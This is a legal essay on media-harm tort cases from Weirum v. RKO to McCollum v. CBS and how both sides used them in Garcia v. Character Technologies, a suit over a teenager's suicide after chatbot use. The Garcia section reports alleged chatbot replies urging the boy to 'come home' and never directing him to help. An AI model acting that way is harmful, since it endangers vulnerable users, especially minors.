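# Media-harm tort cases as precedents for chatbot liability: Weirum, Olivia N., Herceg, McCollum and Garcia v. Character Technologies

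## The view that foreseeable harm is enough: negligence law and Weirum v. RKO General (1975)

Media-harm tort cases are civil suits over injuries that followed a broadcast, a publication or a recording. The courts must decide whether speakers have to pay when their words lead people to injure themselves or somebody else. US appeal courts decided four such cases between 1975 and 1988 that both sides can now cite in suits over chatbots and suicide, beginning with *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in 2024. In the earliest, *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), a family won damages from a radio station, and the California Supreme Court upheld the award in an opinion by Justice Stanley Mosk. The plaintiffs lost in the other three, *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987) and *McCollum v. CBS* (1988).

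### Negligence and the duty of care

The family in *Weirum* relied on ordinary negligence law. Negligence is a civil wrong in which someone injures another person by failing to take the reasonable care they owed that person. A plaintiff has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link between the breach and the injury, and damages. A defendant who had no legal duty to take reasonable care toward the plaintiff is not liable for negligence, however careless they were.

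California law starts from a position that favors plaintiffs. Everyone must generally use reasonable care to avoid injuring others, though courts may narrow that duty in some circumstances for policy reasons, as Justice Kruger restated for the state's Supreme Court in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). The court had listed those considerations in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), and *The Death of Palsgraf* (1979), a comment in the San Diego Law Review, reproduces the list. They include how certain the injury is, how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to it, how morally blameworthy the conduct is, what burden a duty would put on the defendant and the community, and whether insurance is available. The most important factor is foreseeability, which means whether a reasonable person would have anticipated the kind of harm that happened, even if not the particular accident.

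Courts also separate misfeasance, creating a risk by one's own act, from nonfeasance, failing to help someone at risk. A passer-by who sees a stranger struggling in a river usually has no legal duty to help. Liability for nonfeasance largely depends on a special relationship between the parties, and without one a suit can end before trial. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, athletes accused the US Olympic Committee of failing to protect them from a coach's sexual abuse. According to Justia's summary, the court upheld the committee's dismissal from the case because the athletes had not adequately alleged such a relationship.

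### Why the First Amendment reaches a private lawsuit

The First Amendment restrains government, but it can also apply to a negligence suit between private parties. Alabama's Supreme Court had held that it did not reach private suits when it upheld a libel award to a Montgomery city commissioner over an advertisement in the New York Times. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). It reasoned that the Alabama courts had exercised state power by applying a rule of law that penalized speech, even though the rule was judge-made and a private person had invoked it.

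The justices added that damages can deter speech more than a criminal statute does. The award was a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel law, and the newspaper had none of a criminal defendant's safeguards, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. Other plaintiffs could sue over the same advertisement, and some already had. For fear of being sued, a publisher in that position will drop true and lawful statements along with false ones, which lawyers call a chilling effect. However, the rule in *Sullivan* applied only to public officials suing over criticism of their official conduct, who had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The court did not address what someone with a physical injury must prove.

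One candidate for that missing standard comes from a criminal case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to film a rally, where he spoke of possible "revengeance" if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to "suppress" white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the statute punished mere advocacy. It held that a state may forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when the speech is directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

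A careless speaker who should have foreseen an injury but never aimed to cause a lawless act is liable in negligence but protected under *Brandenburg*. Much of the argument over media-harm cases is about which standard applies. *Brandenburg* concerned criminal punishment for political advocacy, so it did not settle the question for civil suits over other kinds of speech.

### The KHJ contest

RKO General owned KHJ, a Los Angeles rock station. In the summer of 1970, KHJ had 48 percent of the area's teenage audience, and its nearest rival had 13 percent. To attract more listeners and raise advertising revenue, the station launched a July promotion called "The Super Summer Spectacular," with a budget of about $40,000.

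On July 16 the disc jockey Donald Steele Revert, known on air as "The Real Don Steele," drove around the metropolitan area in a conspicuous red car. He reported his position and next destination to the station, which broadcast them. The first person to find him and meet a condition, such as answering a question or having a particular item of clothing, won cash and a brief interview on air. One announcement put the prize at twenty-five dollars. Another said that Steele had "bread to spread," meaning money to give away, and that he could be in listeners' neighborhood at any time. An announcer joked that he was giving a warning "so that you can get your kids out of the street."

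Robert Sentner, 17, and Marsha Baime, 19, heard that Steele was heading for Canoga Park and drove there separately, but someone else had already claimed the prize. Each decided, without knowing of the other, to follow Steele's car and be first at the next stop. For several miles they jockeyed for the position closest to him, at speeds of up to 80 miles an hour. Nobody contended that Steele himself broke the speed limit. At 11:13 both heard the station announce that he was on his way to Thousand Oaks and "may stop along the way." When Steele left the freeway, one of the two, trying to follow, forced another motorist's car onto the center divider. The car overturned, and its driver, who had no part in the contest, died. Baime stopped to report the accident. Sentner told a passing officer about it, went on after Steele, and collected a cash prize.

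The dead man's wife and children sued both drivers, RKO General, and the maker of his car. Sentner settled before trial for the limit of his insurance. The jury cleared the carmaker and returned a verdict of $300,000 against Baime and KHJ, and only KHJ appealed.

### How the court found a duty

KHJ argued that nothing in the record showed a foreseeable risk to the man who died. Mosk answered that duty is a question of law for judges, but that foreseeability, the main consideration in deciding duty, is a question of fact for the jury. The jurors had necessarily found the risk foreseeable when they ruled for the family, so the seven justices had to decide only whether substantial evidence supported that finding. They thought it plainly did. Young people were out of school and looking for relief from boredom, and the station offered money and a moment of fame to whoever reached Steele first.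 Steele had testified that he had previously noticed cars following him and that he sometimes saw the same contestants at consecutive stops.

*The Death of Palsgraf* argued that with this step the court had in effect handed the whole duty question to juries. A judge who finds no duty can end a suit early, for example on a demurrer, California's name for a motion to dismiss, which argues that the claim fails even if every alleged fact is true. If foreseeability determines duty and jurors decide what was foreseeable, judges can rarely end suits this way. The comment traced California appeals from the next few years that let claims go forward against a landlord who had not warned a new tenant about a rapist, and against a city whose undercover police had started a car chase. It also found that judges still refused to recognize a duty on policy grounds, as when a former pupil sued a school district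 for failing to provide an adequate education.

The California Supreme Court continued to cite *Weirum* on this point, as Chief Justice Bird did in *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a personal injury suit unrelated to speech. But in *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), the court separated the roles of judge and jury more carefully, in a footnote excerpted by the legal research service Alexi. A judge deciding duty asks whether "the category of negligent conduct at issue" is likely enough to cause that kind of harm, rather than whether this plaintiff's injury was foreseeable from this defendant's conduct. Jurors then consider foreseeability in deciding whether the particular defendant was careless and whether the carelessness caused the injury. A media company sued in California today is therefore in a better position than KHJ was, because it can ask a judge to rule on a whole category of conduct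 before any jury hears the facts.

KHJ also pointed out that nobody had been harmed in the contest before. Mosk replied that this confused foreseeability with hindsight, because by that reasoning the first victim of any dangerous scheme could never recover damages.

The station also could not avoid liability on the ground that two teenagers, rather than its own staff, had driven recklessly. A defendant may normally assume that other people will behave carefully, unless their carelessness is foreseeable. The broadcasts were negligent because excited young contestants were likely to drive recklessly, so the station was not excused when they did.

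Foreseeability alone did not decide the case, because almost every act carries some conceivable danger. Mosk wrote that liability follows only if the risk is unreasonable, meaning that the gravity and likelihood of the harm outweigh the usefulness of the conduct. The contest created a risk of death in high-speed chases. Its benefits were some entertainment and some advertising revenue, which the station could have gotten from a contest that did not send listeners racing along public roads. Weighing risk against usefulness was easy for a giveaway, but it would be much harder for a news report or a novel, where a court would have to put a value on the expression itself. The opinion contains no guidance on how to do that.

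KHJ relied on section 315 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law. Under that section, a person has no duty to control what third parties do unless a special relationship exists, and KHJ had none with the two drivers or with the man who died. Mosk held that the section deals with nonfeasance, a failure to act, such as not rescuing someone. The family complained that KHJ had created the risk, which is misfeasance, and the ordinary duty of care applies to misfeasance without any special relationship. Mosk relied on a 1925 Utah case, *Shafer v. Keeley Ice Cream Co.*, in which employees on a parade float threw candy into a crowd and children running for it injured a spectator. The company was responsible because its own act had caused the children to run.

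Finally, the station warned of unlimited liability. A college might have to compensate a fan hurt while hurrying to buy one of the last tickets, and a department store might have to pay for injuries in the rush to a "while-they-last" sale. Mosk thought the contest was different because KHJ had set out to produce a race on public streets, whereas haste at a sale is a by-product of scarce goods. The station had also sped up the race with "repeated importuning by radio" to be the very first to arrive. Importuning means repeatedly urging someone to act, and the word mattered a good deal to later courts.

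The trial judge instructed the jury that a person who undertakes to direct another's action must do so with due care, which sounds broader than anything the California Supreme Court held. The court did not decide whether this instruction was correct law. It held that KHJ could not challenge the substance of the instruction because KHJ had requested a similar one.

### What the court left open about speech

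KHJ raised the First Amendment, and the court rejected the argument in one paragraph, without citing any authority. Mosk wrote that the issue was civil accountability for the foreseeable results of a broadcast that created an undue risk, and that the Constitution does not permit physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act." He cited neither *Brandenburg*, decided six years earlier, nor *Sullivan* anywhere in the opinion.

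The omission matters because the verdict would probably have failed the *Brandenburg* test. The danger was imminent enough, because both drivers heard a new announcement shortly before the crash. But KHJ urged its listeners to arrive first, and none of the announcements quoted in the opinion urged anyone to speed or break any other law, so it is hard to call them "directed to" lawless action. If the result is right, some speech that falls short of incitement can still lead to damages, but the court did not explain which speech.

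Read literally, the paragraph would cover any broadcast, including a violent film or a sad song, if a jury found that it created a foreseeable and unreasonable risk of physical harm. A narrower reading covers only promotions in which a company tells people where to go and rewards them for getting there quickly, so that the injury comes from following directions rather than from an idea. This reading fits the facts better, but its support comes from Mosk's discussion of ticket queues and department-store sales, where he was limiting the duty of care, not interpreting the Constitution. He offered no test for distinguishing a dangerous promotion from a dangerous idea. Later courts supplied one by limiting *Weirum* to similar facts. They were free to do so on the constitutional question in particular because a state supreme court's rulings bind the lower courts of its own state, but the U.S.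 Supreme Court has the final word on the First Amendment.

### A later radio contest

A Sacramento jury reached a similar result against another broadcaster in 2009. In January 2007, KDND-FM had held a water-drinking contest with a video game console as first prize. Jennifer Strange, a 28-year-old mother of three, died of water intoxication hours after taking part. According to the Media Law Resource Center's *MediaLawLetter October 2009* (2009), the jury awarded her family $16,577,118 against the station's owner, Entercom Sacramento, and cleared the parent company. The defense argued, as KHJ had, that nobody could have foreseen the death. The family's lawyers responded with recordings of callers warning on air that the stunt was dangerous. Broadcast Law Blog reported that station employees had apparently ignored or minimized the warnings. Jurors also heard that the company had a written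 policy against dangerous contests. They found by ten votes to two that Strange had not been negligent herself.

The verdict suggests that foreseeability remained a workable basis for holding a station liable for its own contest. It adds little about liability for speech, because the station had physically run the event that killed a contestant, whereas KHJ had acted on its listeners only through the radio. The Media Law Resource Center's account of the trial also mentions neither *Weirum* nor a First Amendment defense. *16 Million Dollar Verdict in Strange Wrongful Death Case* (Wilson, 2016) relayed industry reports that Entercom's insurer would pay the judgment in full and that no appeal would follow. No appeals court reviewed the verdict, and a jury's verdict does not bind other courts, so *Strange v. Entercom* did not change the law of *Weirum*.

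## The view that only incitement is enough: Olivia N., Herceg and McCollum

Six years after *Weirum*, a lower California court narrowed it in *Olivia N.*, a case about a television film. The broadcaster had not offered viewers a prize or told them where to go. The court held that foreseeable harm was not enough and required proof of incitement under the *Brandenburg* standard. Judges later took the same approach to a magazine article in *Herceg* and a rock album in *McCollum*.

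### Olivia N. v. NBC (1981)

On September 10, 1974, NBC broadcast *Born Innocent*, a film about the harm that a state-run home does to a teenage girl. In one scene, four other girls sexually assault her. Four days later, several minors attacked a nine-year-old girl in a similar way on a San Francisco beach. The courts called her Olivia N. Her lawyers alleged that the attackers had watched and discussed the scene and decided to copy it. They also alleged that NBC knew of research on violence and children and, to attract the largest possible audience, had shown the film without a proper warning.

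The first trial judge watched the film, found that it did not encourage violence, and ruled for NBC before jury selection. The California Court of Appeal reversed in 1977 because Olivia N. had a right to a jury under the state constitution. Justice Christian added that if a jury did award damages, judges would still have to decide whether the First Amendment allowed the award.

At the second trial, Olivia N.'s lawyer told the jury that the plaintiffs would not try to prove incitement, meaning that NBC had told or encouraged anyone to commit such a crime. They would rely on "stimulation, foreseeability, negligence, proximate cause." NBC then asked for a nonsuit, a ruling that the plaintiff's evidence could not support a verdict even if jurors believed all of it. The judge granted it, and the Court of Appeal affirmed in December 1981, in a second opinion by Christian (available on Justia).

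Because of the lawyer's concession, the appeal was only about which standard applied. Olivia N. argued that negligence was enough or, alternatively, that the court should define incitement differently for cases like hers. Christian rejected both arguments. He reasoned that networks exposed to negligence suits would avoid controversial material, and adults might be left with only what is fit for children. This reasoning applies however careless NBC had been, because it concerns programs that other broadcasters would decide not to make.

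Her lawyers also suggested treating fiction differently from news and documentaries. Christian thought the line was too blurred, because fiction can carry a political message and a child can just as easily imitate something in a news report. Under the proposed rule, *Born Innocent*, a drama about abuse in state homes, would have had less protection than a documentary on the same subject.

Olivia N. relied on *Weirum*, and Christian answered that the opinion's broad language had to be read in light of the facts of that case. KHJ was liable for urging listeners to act dangerously, whereas the attackers had acted only "on the stimulus of the broadcast." Christian described KHJ as having encouraged listeners "to speed to announced locations," which is slightly stronger than the wording of the announcements. Still, KHJ had asked its audience to race, unlike NBC, which had not asked its audience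 to do anything.

The decision is binding precedent for trial courts throughout California, which must follow it. It is persuasive precedent for other panels of the Court of Appeal, the California Supreme Court and courts elsewhere, which may follow it if it convinces them. The California Supreme Court declined to hear Olivia N.'s appeal, but this did not endorse the decision, and *Weirum* remained the higher authority.

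### Herceg v. Hustler (1987)

The plaintiffs in *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (5th Cir. 1987) had persuaded a jury that a magazine article was incitement. In August 1981, Hustler, a pornographic magazine, printed a two-page article about a sexual practice that often kills people who try it. An editor's note told readers not to attempt it, and the article warned at least ten times that it was dangerous or deadly. It also described the pleasure people sought from the practice and explained what they did. Troy D., who was 14, read the article, tried the practice and died. His friend Andy V. found his body the next morning, with the magazine open at the article.

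Troy's mother, Diane Herceg, sued in federal court in Texas along with Andy V. Their claims included negligence and product liability, which is a maker's liability for injury caused by a defective product. The trial judge dismissed those claims but allowed them to add one for incitement. After hearing experts from both sides, the jury awarded Herceg $69,000 in compensation and $100,000 in punitive damages. It awarded Andy V. $3,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages.

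Judge Alvin Rubin, writing for the majority, accepted that Troy had read the article immediately beforehand and that no psychological disorder explained his reaction. Appeal judges normally defer to a jury's verdict if the evidence supports it, but in First Amendment cases they must review the record themselves and decide whether the speech falls into an unprotected category. A plaintiff who wins at trial therefore has to win the central argument again on appeal, where Herceg lost it.

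According to Rubin, *Brandenburg* would require her to prove four things:

- The practice was a lawless act.
- Hustler advocated it.
- The article went beyond advocacy and amounted to incitement.
- The incitement was directed to imminent action.

The claim failed because Rubin found that no fair reading could make the article advocacy of the practice, even if it described the pleasures in glowing terms. The plaintiffs also objected to the amount of detail, which Hustler had adapted from a psychiatrist's journal article. Rubin allowed that detail might matter in some cases but found that this article did not contain enough to lose First Amendment protection. The court did not decide whether the practice was illegal in Texas, or whether *Brandenburg* applies only to advocacy of crime.

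Rubin also doubted that *Brandenburg* fitted the case. Incitement law grew out of fear of crowds, and the opinion quotes John Stuart Mill's example of a verbal attack on corn dealers, which should be free in print but may be punished when delivered to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. The boy in *Herceg* was alone with a magazine. A publisher could use Rubin's doubt to argue that written material never incites anyone in the legal sense, and a plaintiff could reply that courts should use some other test for a lone reader.

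Rubin would not adopt a weaker test for non-political speech that had caused real harm. Under one, judges would have to rank speech by its worth, and an article about crack cocaine or hang-gliding could lead to liability just as easily. He thought *Weirum* offered no guidance on separating dangerous ideas from immediately dangerous speech. KHJ's announcements were promotional, so they may have had only limited protection. They also did not urge contestants to be careful, whereas Hustler's article, at least in its explicit words, tried to dissuade readers from attempting what it described.

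The plaintiffs asked the court to uphold the award for negligence instead. Rubin refused because the trial had not been about negligence, so the jury had made no findings on it and Hustler had not prepared a defense against it. *Herceg* therefore decided only the incitement claim. The majority's comments against negligence liability were not necessary to the result, so later courts can give them less weight. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but not the state courts there.

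### Judge Jones's separate opinion

Judge Edith Jones agreed that the award could not stand, but only because the plaintiffs had not appealed the dismissal of their other claims. She thought the majority had gone much further than it needed to and had given Hustler almost complete protection from tort suits.

Jones first objected to how everyone had framed the case. She argued that *Brandenburg* limits what a state may punish, and that the trial judge had wrongly treated it as the definition of a civil wrong. In her view, a court should first ask what wrong Texas law recognizes, and only then how far the Constitution restricts the claim. She suggested negligence or attractive nuisance, a doctrine about dangerous things that draw children.

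To answer the constitutional question, Jones proposed weighing the state's interest against the value of the speech, as the U.S. Supreme Court had done in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). The Court had let a business recover presumed and punitive damages for a careless, false credit report because speech on a purely private matter has less protection. Jones reasoned that a child's life must matter at least as much as a reputation. Against that interest she weighed the speech of a magazine that, in her view, sold sexual arousal and not ideas. Hustler knew that many of its readers were adolescents, even though shops kept it in the adults-only section, and it should have known that a warning may tempt such readers to try what it warns against.

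Jones did not think the chilling effect was a serious problem. Damages would come only after publication, for harm the publication had directly caused, and publishers could insure against them. Hustler was profitable and unlikely to be deterred, and nobody else had sued over the article. If liability did suppress some material that caused deaths, the state had a compelling interest in that result. Jones was also impatient with the hang-gliding comparison, since drawing lines is a judge's job. She wrote that no federal court had held that "death is a legitimate price to pay for freedom of speech."

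Her point about the order of the questions would apply to any publisher. The balancing argument is harder to extend because it depends heavily on the low value she gave to pornography. It also conflicts somewhat with her account of the danger, since she argued that Hustler's appeal had nothing to do with conveying ideas, but by her own description the information in the article made it dangerous. Her opinion is not binding, though a plaintiff can cite it as persuasive.

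### McCollum v. CBS (1988)

In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc* (1988), decided by the California Court of Appeal, the plaintiffs did allege incitement. John McCollum, a 19-year-old with serious emotional problems and a drinking problem, died by suicide in October 1984 while listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. His parents sued Osbourne, CBS and others involved in the music. Judge John Cole dismissed the suit in 1986, saying it "reads more like a novel than a legal pleading," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Claiming Ozzy Osbourne Song Led to Suicide Dismissed* (1986). Because he dismissed it on a demurrer, the appeal judges took the parents' allegations as true.

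The parents alleged that Osbourne and CBS had sought an audience that included troubled adolescents and young adults, and knew that many of them were struggling with alienation, questions of identity and drug or alcohol abuse. They said Osbourne had a "special relationship" with these fans because he was a cult figure to them, sang about problems like theirs and addressed the listener as "you." They alleged that one song, "Suicide Solution," presented suicide as the only way out and contained lines, sung at one and a half times normal speed and missing from the printed lyrics, that urged listeners to act.

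Justice Croskey held that the First Amendment barred the claims. Incitement required that the defendants intended the music to bring about listeners' imminent suicide and that the music was likely to do so, and Croskey found neither. Apart from the hidden lines, nothing in the songs was a command to act immediately, and McCollum had not been listening to "Suicide Solution" when he died. At most, the lyrics expressed the view that suicide is acceptable when life becomes unendurable, and Osbourne was free to advocate that view. Croskey added that reasonable people understand lyrics as figurative, not as literal orders.

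The parents in *McCollum* wanted a jury to decide whether the music was incitement, and cited the 1977 ruling in *Olivia N.* The court read that ruling as purely procedural. It concluded that a jury had nothing to decide because the alleged facts could not amount to incitement, and added that a quick dismissal would reduce the chilling effect of litigation.

The court also ruled that, even without the First Amendment, the defendants had owed no duty of care under the *Rowland v. Christian* factors, which courts use to decide when a duty exists. The heavier the burden a duty would create, the more foreseeable the harm must be, and the court thought restricting artistic expression was a heavy enough burden to require "a very high degree" of foreseeability. It found that McCollum's suicide was not a reasonably foreseeable result of what Croskey called the defendants' "remote artistic activities,"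 and that his death was not closely connected to a recording made years earlier.

This second ruling depends partly on the first. The parents alleged that the defendants knew they were reaching vulnerable people, which would ordinarily make foreseeability at least arguable. The claim failed partly because the court, to protect artistic expression, required a high degree of foreseeability. A defendant whose product is not artistic expression would have a weaker argument for the same high threshold.

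Croskey distinguished *Weirum* in discussing duty. KHJ had urged its listeners on in real time, but Osbourne's songs were recorded long before anyone in the case heard them. Croskey wrote, "There was no dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners." This sentence describes what the parents' case lacked, but it does not establish that interaction would have been enough to create a duty. A plaintiff suing over an interactive product still has an obvious reason to quote it.

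Croskey also suggested that KHJ's "reckless importuning" could be seen as a kind of incitement. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion, which required that the speaker specifically intend the result. Nobody had shown that KHJ intended its listeners to break the law. Croskey reasoned that KHJ's importuning and incitement both carried a very high degree of foreseeable risk, and that in such circumstances negligence liability "does not offend the First Amendment." Read by itself, that passage could allow some negligence claims over speech that was not intended to cause harm.

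The last claim relied on section 401 of California's Penal Code, which makes it a crime to aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The court held that a defendant violates the section only by specifically intending the person's death and directly participating in bringing it about. Selling records to the public met neither requirement, even if the defendants knew that some listeners were fragile.

*McCollum* binds the same courts as *Olivia N.*, and the California Supreme Court again declined review. Both rulings that confined *Weirum* to its facts came from an intermediate court.

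### How far the rule spread

In 1988, Croskey described courts as "universally reluctant" to hold media companies liable without incitement. One such claim arose in Georgia, where an 11-year-old boy partly blinded himself while copying a sound-effects trick from "The Mickey Mouse Club," a program for children aged 6 to 12. A trial judge dismissed his suit, and the Georgia Court of Appeals revived it in *Shannon v. Walt Disney Productions* (1980). The Georgia Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Walt Disney Productions v. Shannon* (1981), eight months before *Olivia N.* was decided. The boy's theory was closer to *Weirum* than Olivia N.'s was, because he claimed that the program had invited children to do something dangerous.

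*DeFilippo v. National Broadcasting Co., Inc.* (Rhode Island Supreme Court, 1982) concerned a 13-year-old who died, apparently while imitating a stunt from "The Tonight Show." A stuntman had warned on air against trying it. The court held that the First Amendment barred the boy's parents' suit, and distinguished *Weirum* as a case of "explicit incitement." It also reasoned that the boy was the only viewer known to have copied the stunt, and that others may have heeded the warning. The trial judge had ruled that a broadcast is not a product, which would defeat a product liability claim, but the Supreme Court did not decide that question.

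*Shannon* and *DeFilippo* bind the courts of their own states. *Waller v. Osbourne* (1991) has less force because a federal trial court's decision does not bind other judges. The parents of another teenager who died by suicide sued over "Suicide Solution," this time alleging a subliminal message. According to H2O's *Willer v. Osbourne*, a casebook summary that misspells the family's name, the judge found no evidence of one and held that the lyrics were at most a philosophical reflection on suicide. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama, affirmed in 1992.

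Defendants also won later suits over a video game, a rap song and a film about street racing. Law professor Eugene Volokh collected these cases in a brief for free-speech groups, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Netflix Wins Lawsuit Over 13 Reasons Why, on Statute of Limitations Grounds*. In the Netflix case, a family sued over a 15-year-old's suicide, objecting both to the series' content and to how Netflix promoted it to particular viewers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, told the lawyers to be ready to discuss *Weirum*. It then ruled for Netflix without deciding the First Amendment question, because the parents had sued too late and the siblings had no right to sue for wrongful death.

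Volokh would limit *Weirum* to speakers who solicit a specific illegal act. With an audience of millions, it is always foreseeable that someone will react harmfully, so a foreseeability test excludes very little speech from liability. But his reading requires treating KHJ's call for listeners to be first as "basically tantamount" to a call to speed.

### Where the rule did not apply

The court that decided *DeFilippo* later allowed a negligence claim over a suicide. In 1993 a Rhode Island television reporter interviewed Bruce Clift by telephone after he had told his wife he was going to kill himself. The station broadcast the interview on its evening news, and he died three minutes later. The court voted 4–1 to reinstate his widow's suit, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court reinstates negligence suit over suicide call*. The majority held that the reporter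 may have been negligent and that the First Amendment did not excuse the press from liability for negligence in general. Unlike the program in *DeFilippo*, which was made for a national audience, the interview was a direct conversation with a man who was threatening suicide.

A different exception covers instructions for crime. Sims, in *Tort Liability for Physical Injuries Allegedly Resulting from Media Speech*, divided the leading cases into instruction, exhortation and inspiration. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) involved instruction. A man murdered three people by following a manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued its publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. For purposes of its motion to end the case, the publisher conceded that it had intended to help criminals. A federal trial judge in Maryland nevertheless ruled for the publisher in 1996, citing *McCollum*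 among other cases.

The Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment does not protect a person who intentionally helps someone commit a crime, even through printed instructions, and that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy, not such assistance. The court distinguished suits over imitation, reasoning that a broadcaster or filmmaker will almost never intend to help a viewer commit a crime. The publisher later settled. *Rice* thus lets plaintiffs avoid the incitement test, but only if they can prove intent to assist, which is much harder than proving negligence. The decision binds federal trial courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

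## Garcia v. Character Technologies: how each side used the media cases

The parties in *Garcia* disagreed about whether the words a chatbot produces are speech, as well as about how much protection they have. The speech question came first, because the incitement rule of *Olivia N.* and *McCollum* helps a defendant only if the First Amendment covers what it distributed. In the 1980s cases, nobody doubted that a television film, a magazine article or a rock album was speech, and the parties argued only about how much protection it had.

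### The allegations

Character.AI is an app that lets users message chatbots, called Characters, that play celebrities, fictional people or roles such as a teacher. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The account that follows comes from her complaint, as summarized in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). No jury has tested these allegations.

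Setzer began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages twelve and up. He talked mostly to personas based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He also used a Character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. According to the complaint, he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone and quit his basketball team. A human therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys persona.

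His parents took away his phone on February 23, 2024. Five days later he found it and promised the Daenerys persona that he would come home to her. The chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he could come home right then, it answered, "please do my sweet king." He died by suicide shortly afterwards. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to a person who could help.

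Garcia's claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. She argued that the company had designed the app badly and had failed to warn of its dangers.

### The motion to dismiss

Character Technologies moved to dismiss the suit in January 2025. In a passage quoted by Law360, it granted that chatbots were new but argued that "the principles requiring dismissal are long settled." Its central claim about precedent, quoted in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025), was that courts had "consistently applied the First Amendment" to dismiss negligence and product liability suits against media and technology companies over harmful speech, including speech that had allegedly led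 a minor to suicide or homicide. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is expression like any other, and nobody can recover damages for its effects unless it falls into an exception such as incitement or obscenity.

It is unclear how many of the four appeals the company relied on. Calvert, who thought a "mountain" of precedent supported the company, named none of them when describing the motion.

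The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' messages, and that damages, or a court order making the Characters less lifelike, would violate that right. Calvert considered this argument critical because it might let the judge avoid asking who is speaking when a chatbot produces a sentence. The argument also meant that the company did not have to defend what the Daenerys persona wrote to a 14-year-old as its own speech.

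According to Calvert, the company separately argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product, and that product liability law does not cover ideas or other intangible material.

### Garcia's reply

Garcia's lawyers answered that output is speech only if it reflects a human being's intention to communicate. They relied on *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), in which the U.S. Supreme Court protected flag burning after asking whether the person intended to convey a particular message. They wrote that language models "are machines without sentience or cognition" and that the company had not shown any intention behind the words. *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) quotes the main passages of their argument.

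They also cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983). In that case, the owners of Blackie the Talking Cat, who collected contributions from the public, objected to buying a business license. The Eleventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial judges in Florida, refused to consider the cat's freedom of speech because a cat is not a person. Character Technologies replied that the court had dealt with the point in three sentences of a humorous footnote and had not discussed listeners' rights.

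Garcia also denied that the company could assert its users' rights, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, and argued that Character.AI had many aspects of a product even if it was partly a service. Bomboy's account of her brief mentions no attempt to distinguish the media cases one by one. Her argument about intention made that unnecessary, because Osbourne and the makers of *Born Innocent* meant something by their work. A rule that protects songwriters and filmmakers doesn't apply to a chatbot's sentences if nobody means anything by them.

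### What the judge decided about speech

Senior Judge Anne Conway heard argument in April 2025 and ruled on May 21. She agreed with the company that it could assert its users' rights. Litigants normally cannot assert other people's rights, but courts make an exception for sellers whose customers would lose access to what they sell. Conway compared Character Technologies to the licensed beer vendor in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), whom the U.S. Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a ban on selling beer to young men.

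This did not win the motion, because a right to receive speech applies only if the Characters' output is speech. The company had compared its Characters to people on social media and to the computer-controlled figures in video games, a medium that the U.S. Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Conway thought the company had not developed these comparisons. The Court had protected games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. Conway wanted equivalent reasons for a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that generates the Characters' text, but in her view the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

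Conway did not adopt Garcia's test either. She accepted that courts use the *Johnson* test for conduct, such as flag burning, and not for words, but she inferred that words must also be expressive to count as speech. For guidance, she looked to Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media sites moderate posts. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm written to remove posts that take a particular position carries out a human choice, but she asked whether that would still be true if a site's owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it determine which ones were hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation "at this stage of the litigation."

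Conway postponed the question, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech." She cited another Florida decision that had refused to dismiss a case "in its infancy" when there was no binding authority and other courts disagreed. Some headlines incorrectly reported this as a ruling that the output is not speech, including Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) and the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

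A footnote in the order may have added to the confusion by citing the talking-cat case and saying that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. Whether a chatbot has rights is a separate question from whether people have a right to read its output, and Conway had just allowed the company to assert its readers' rights.

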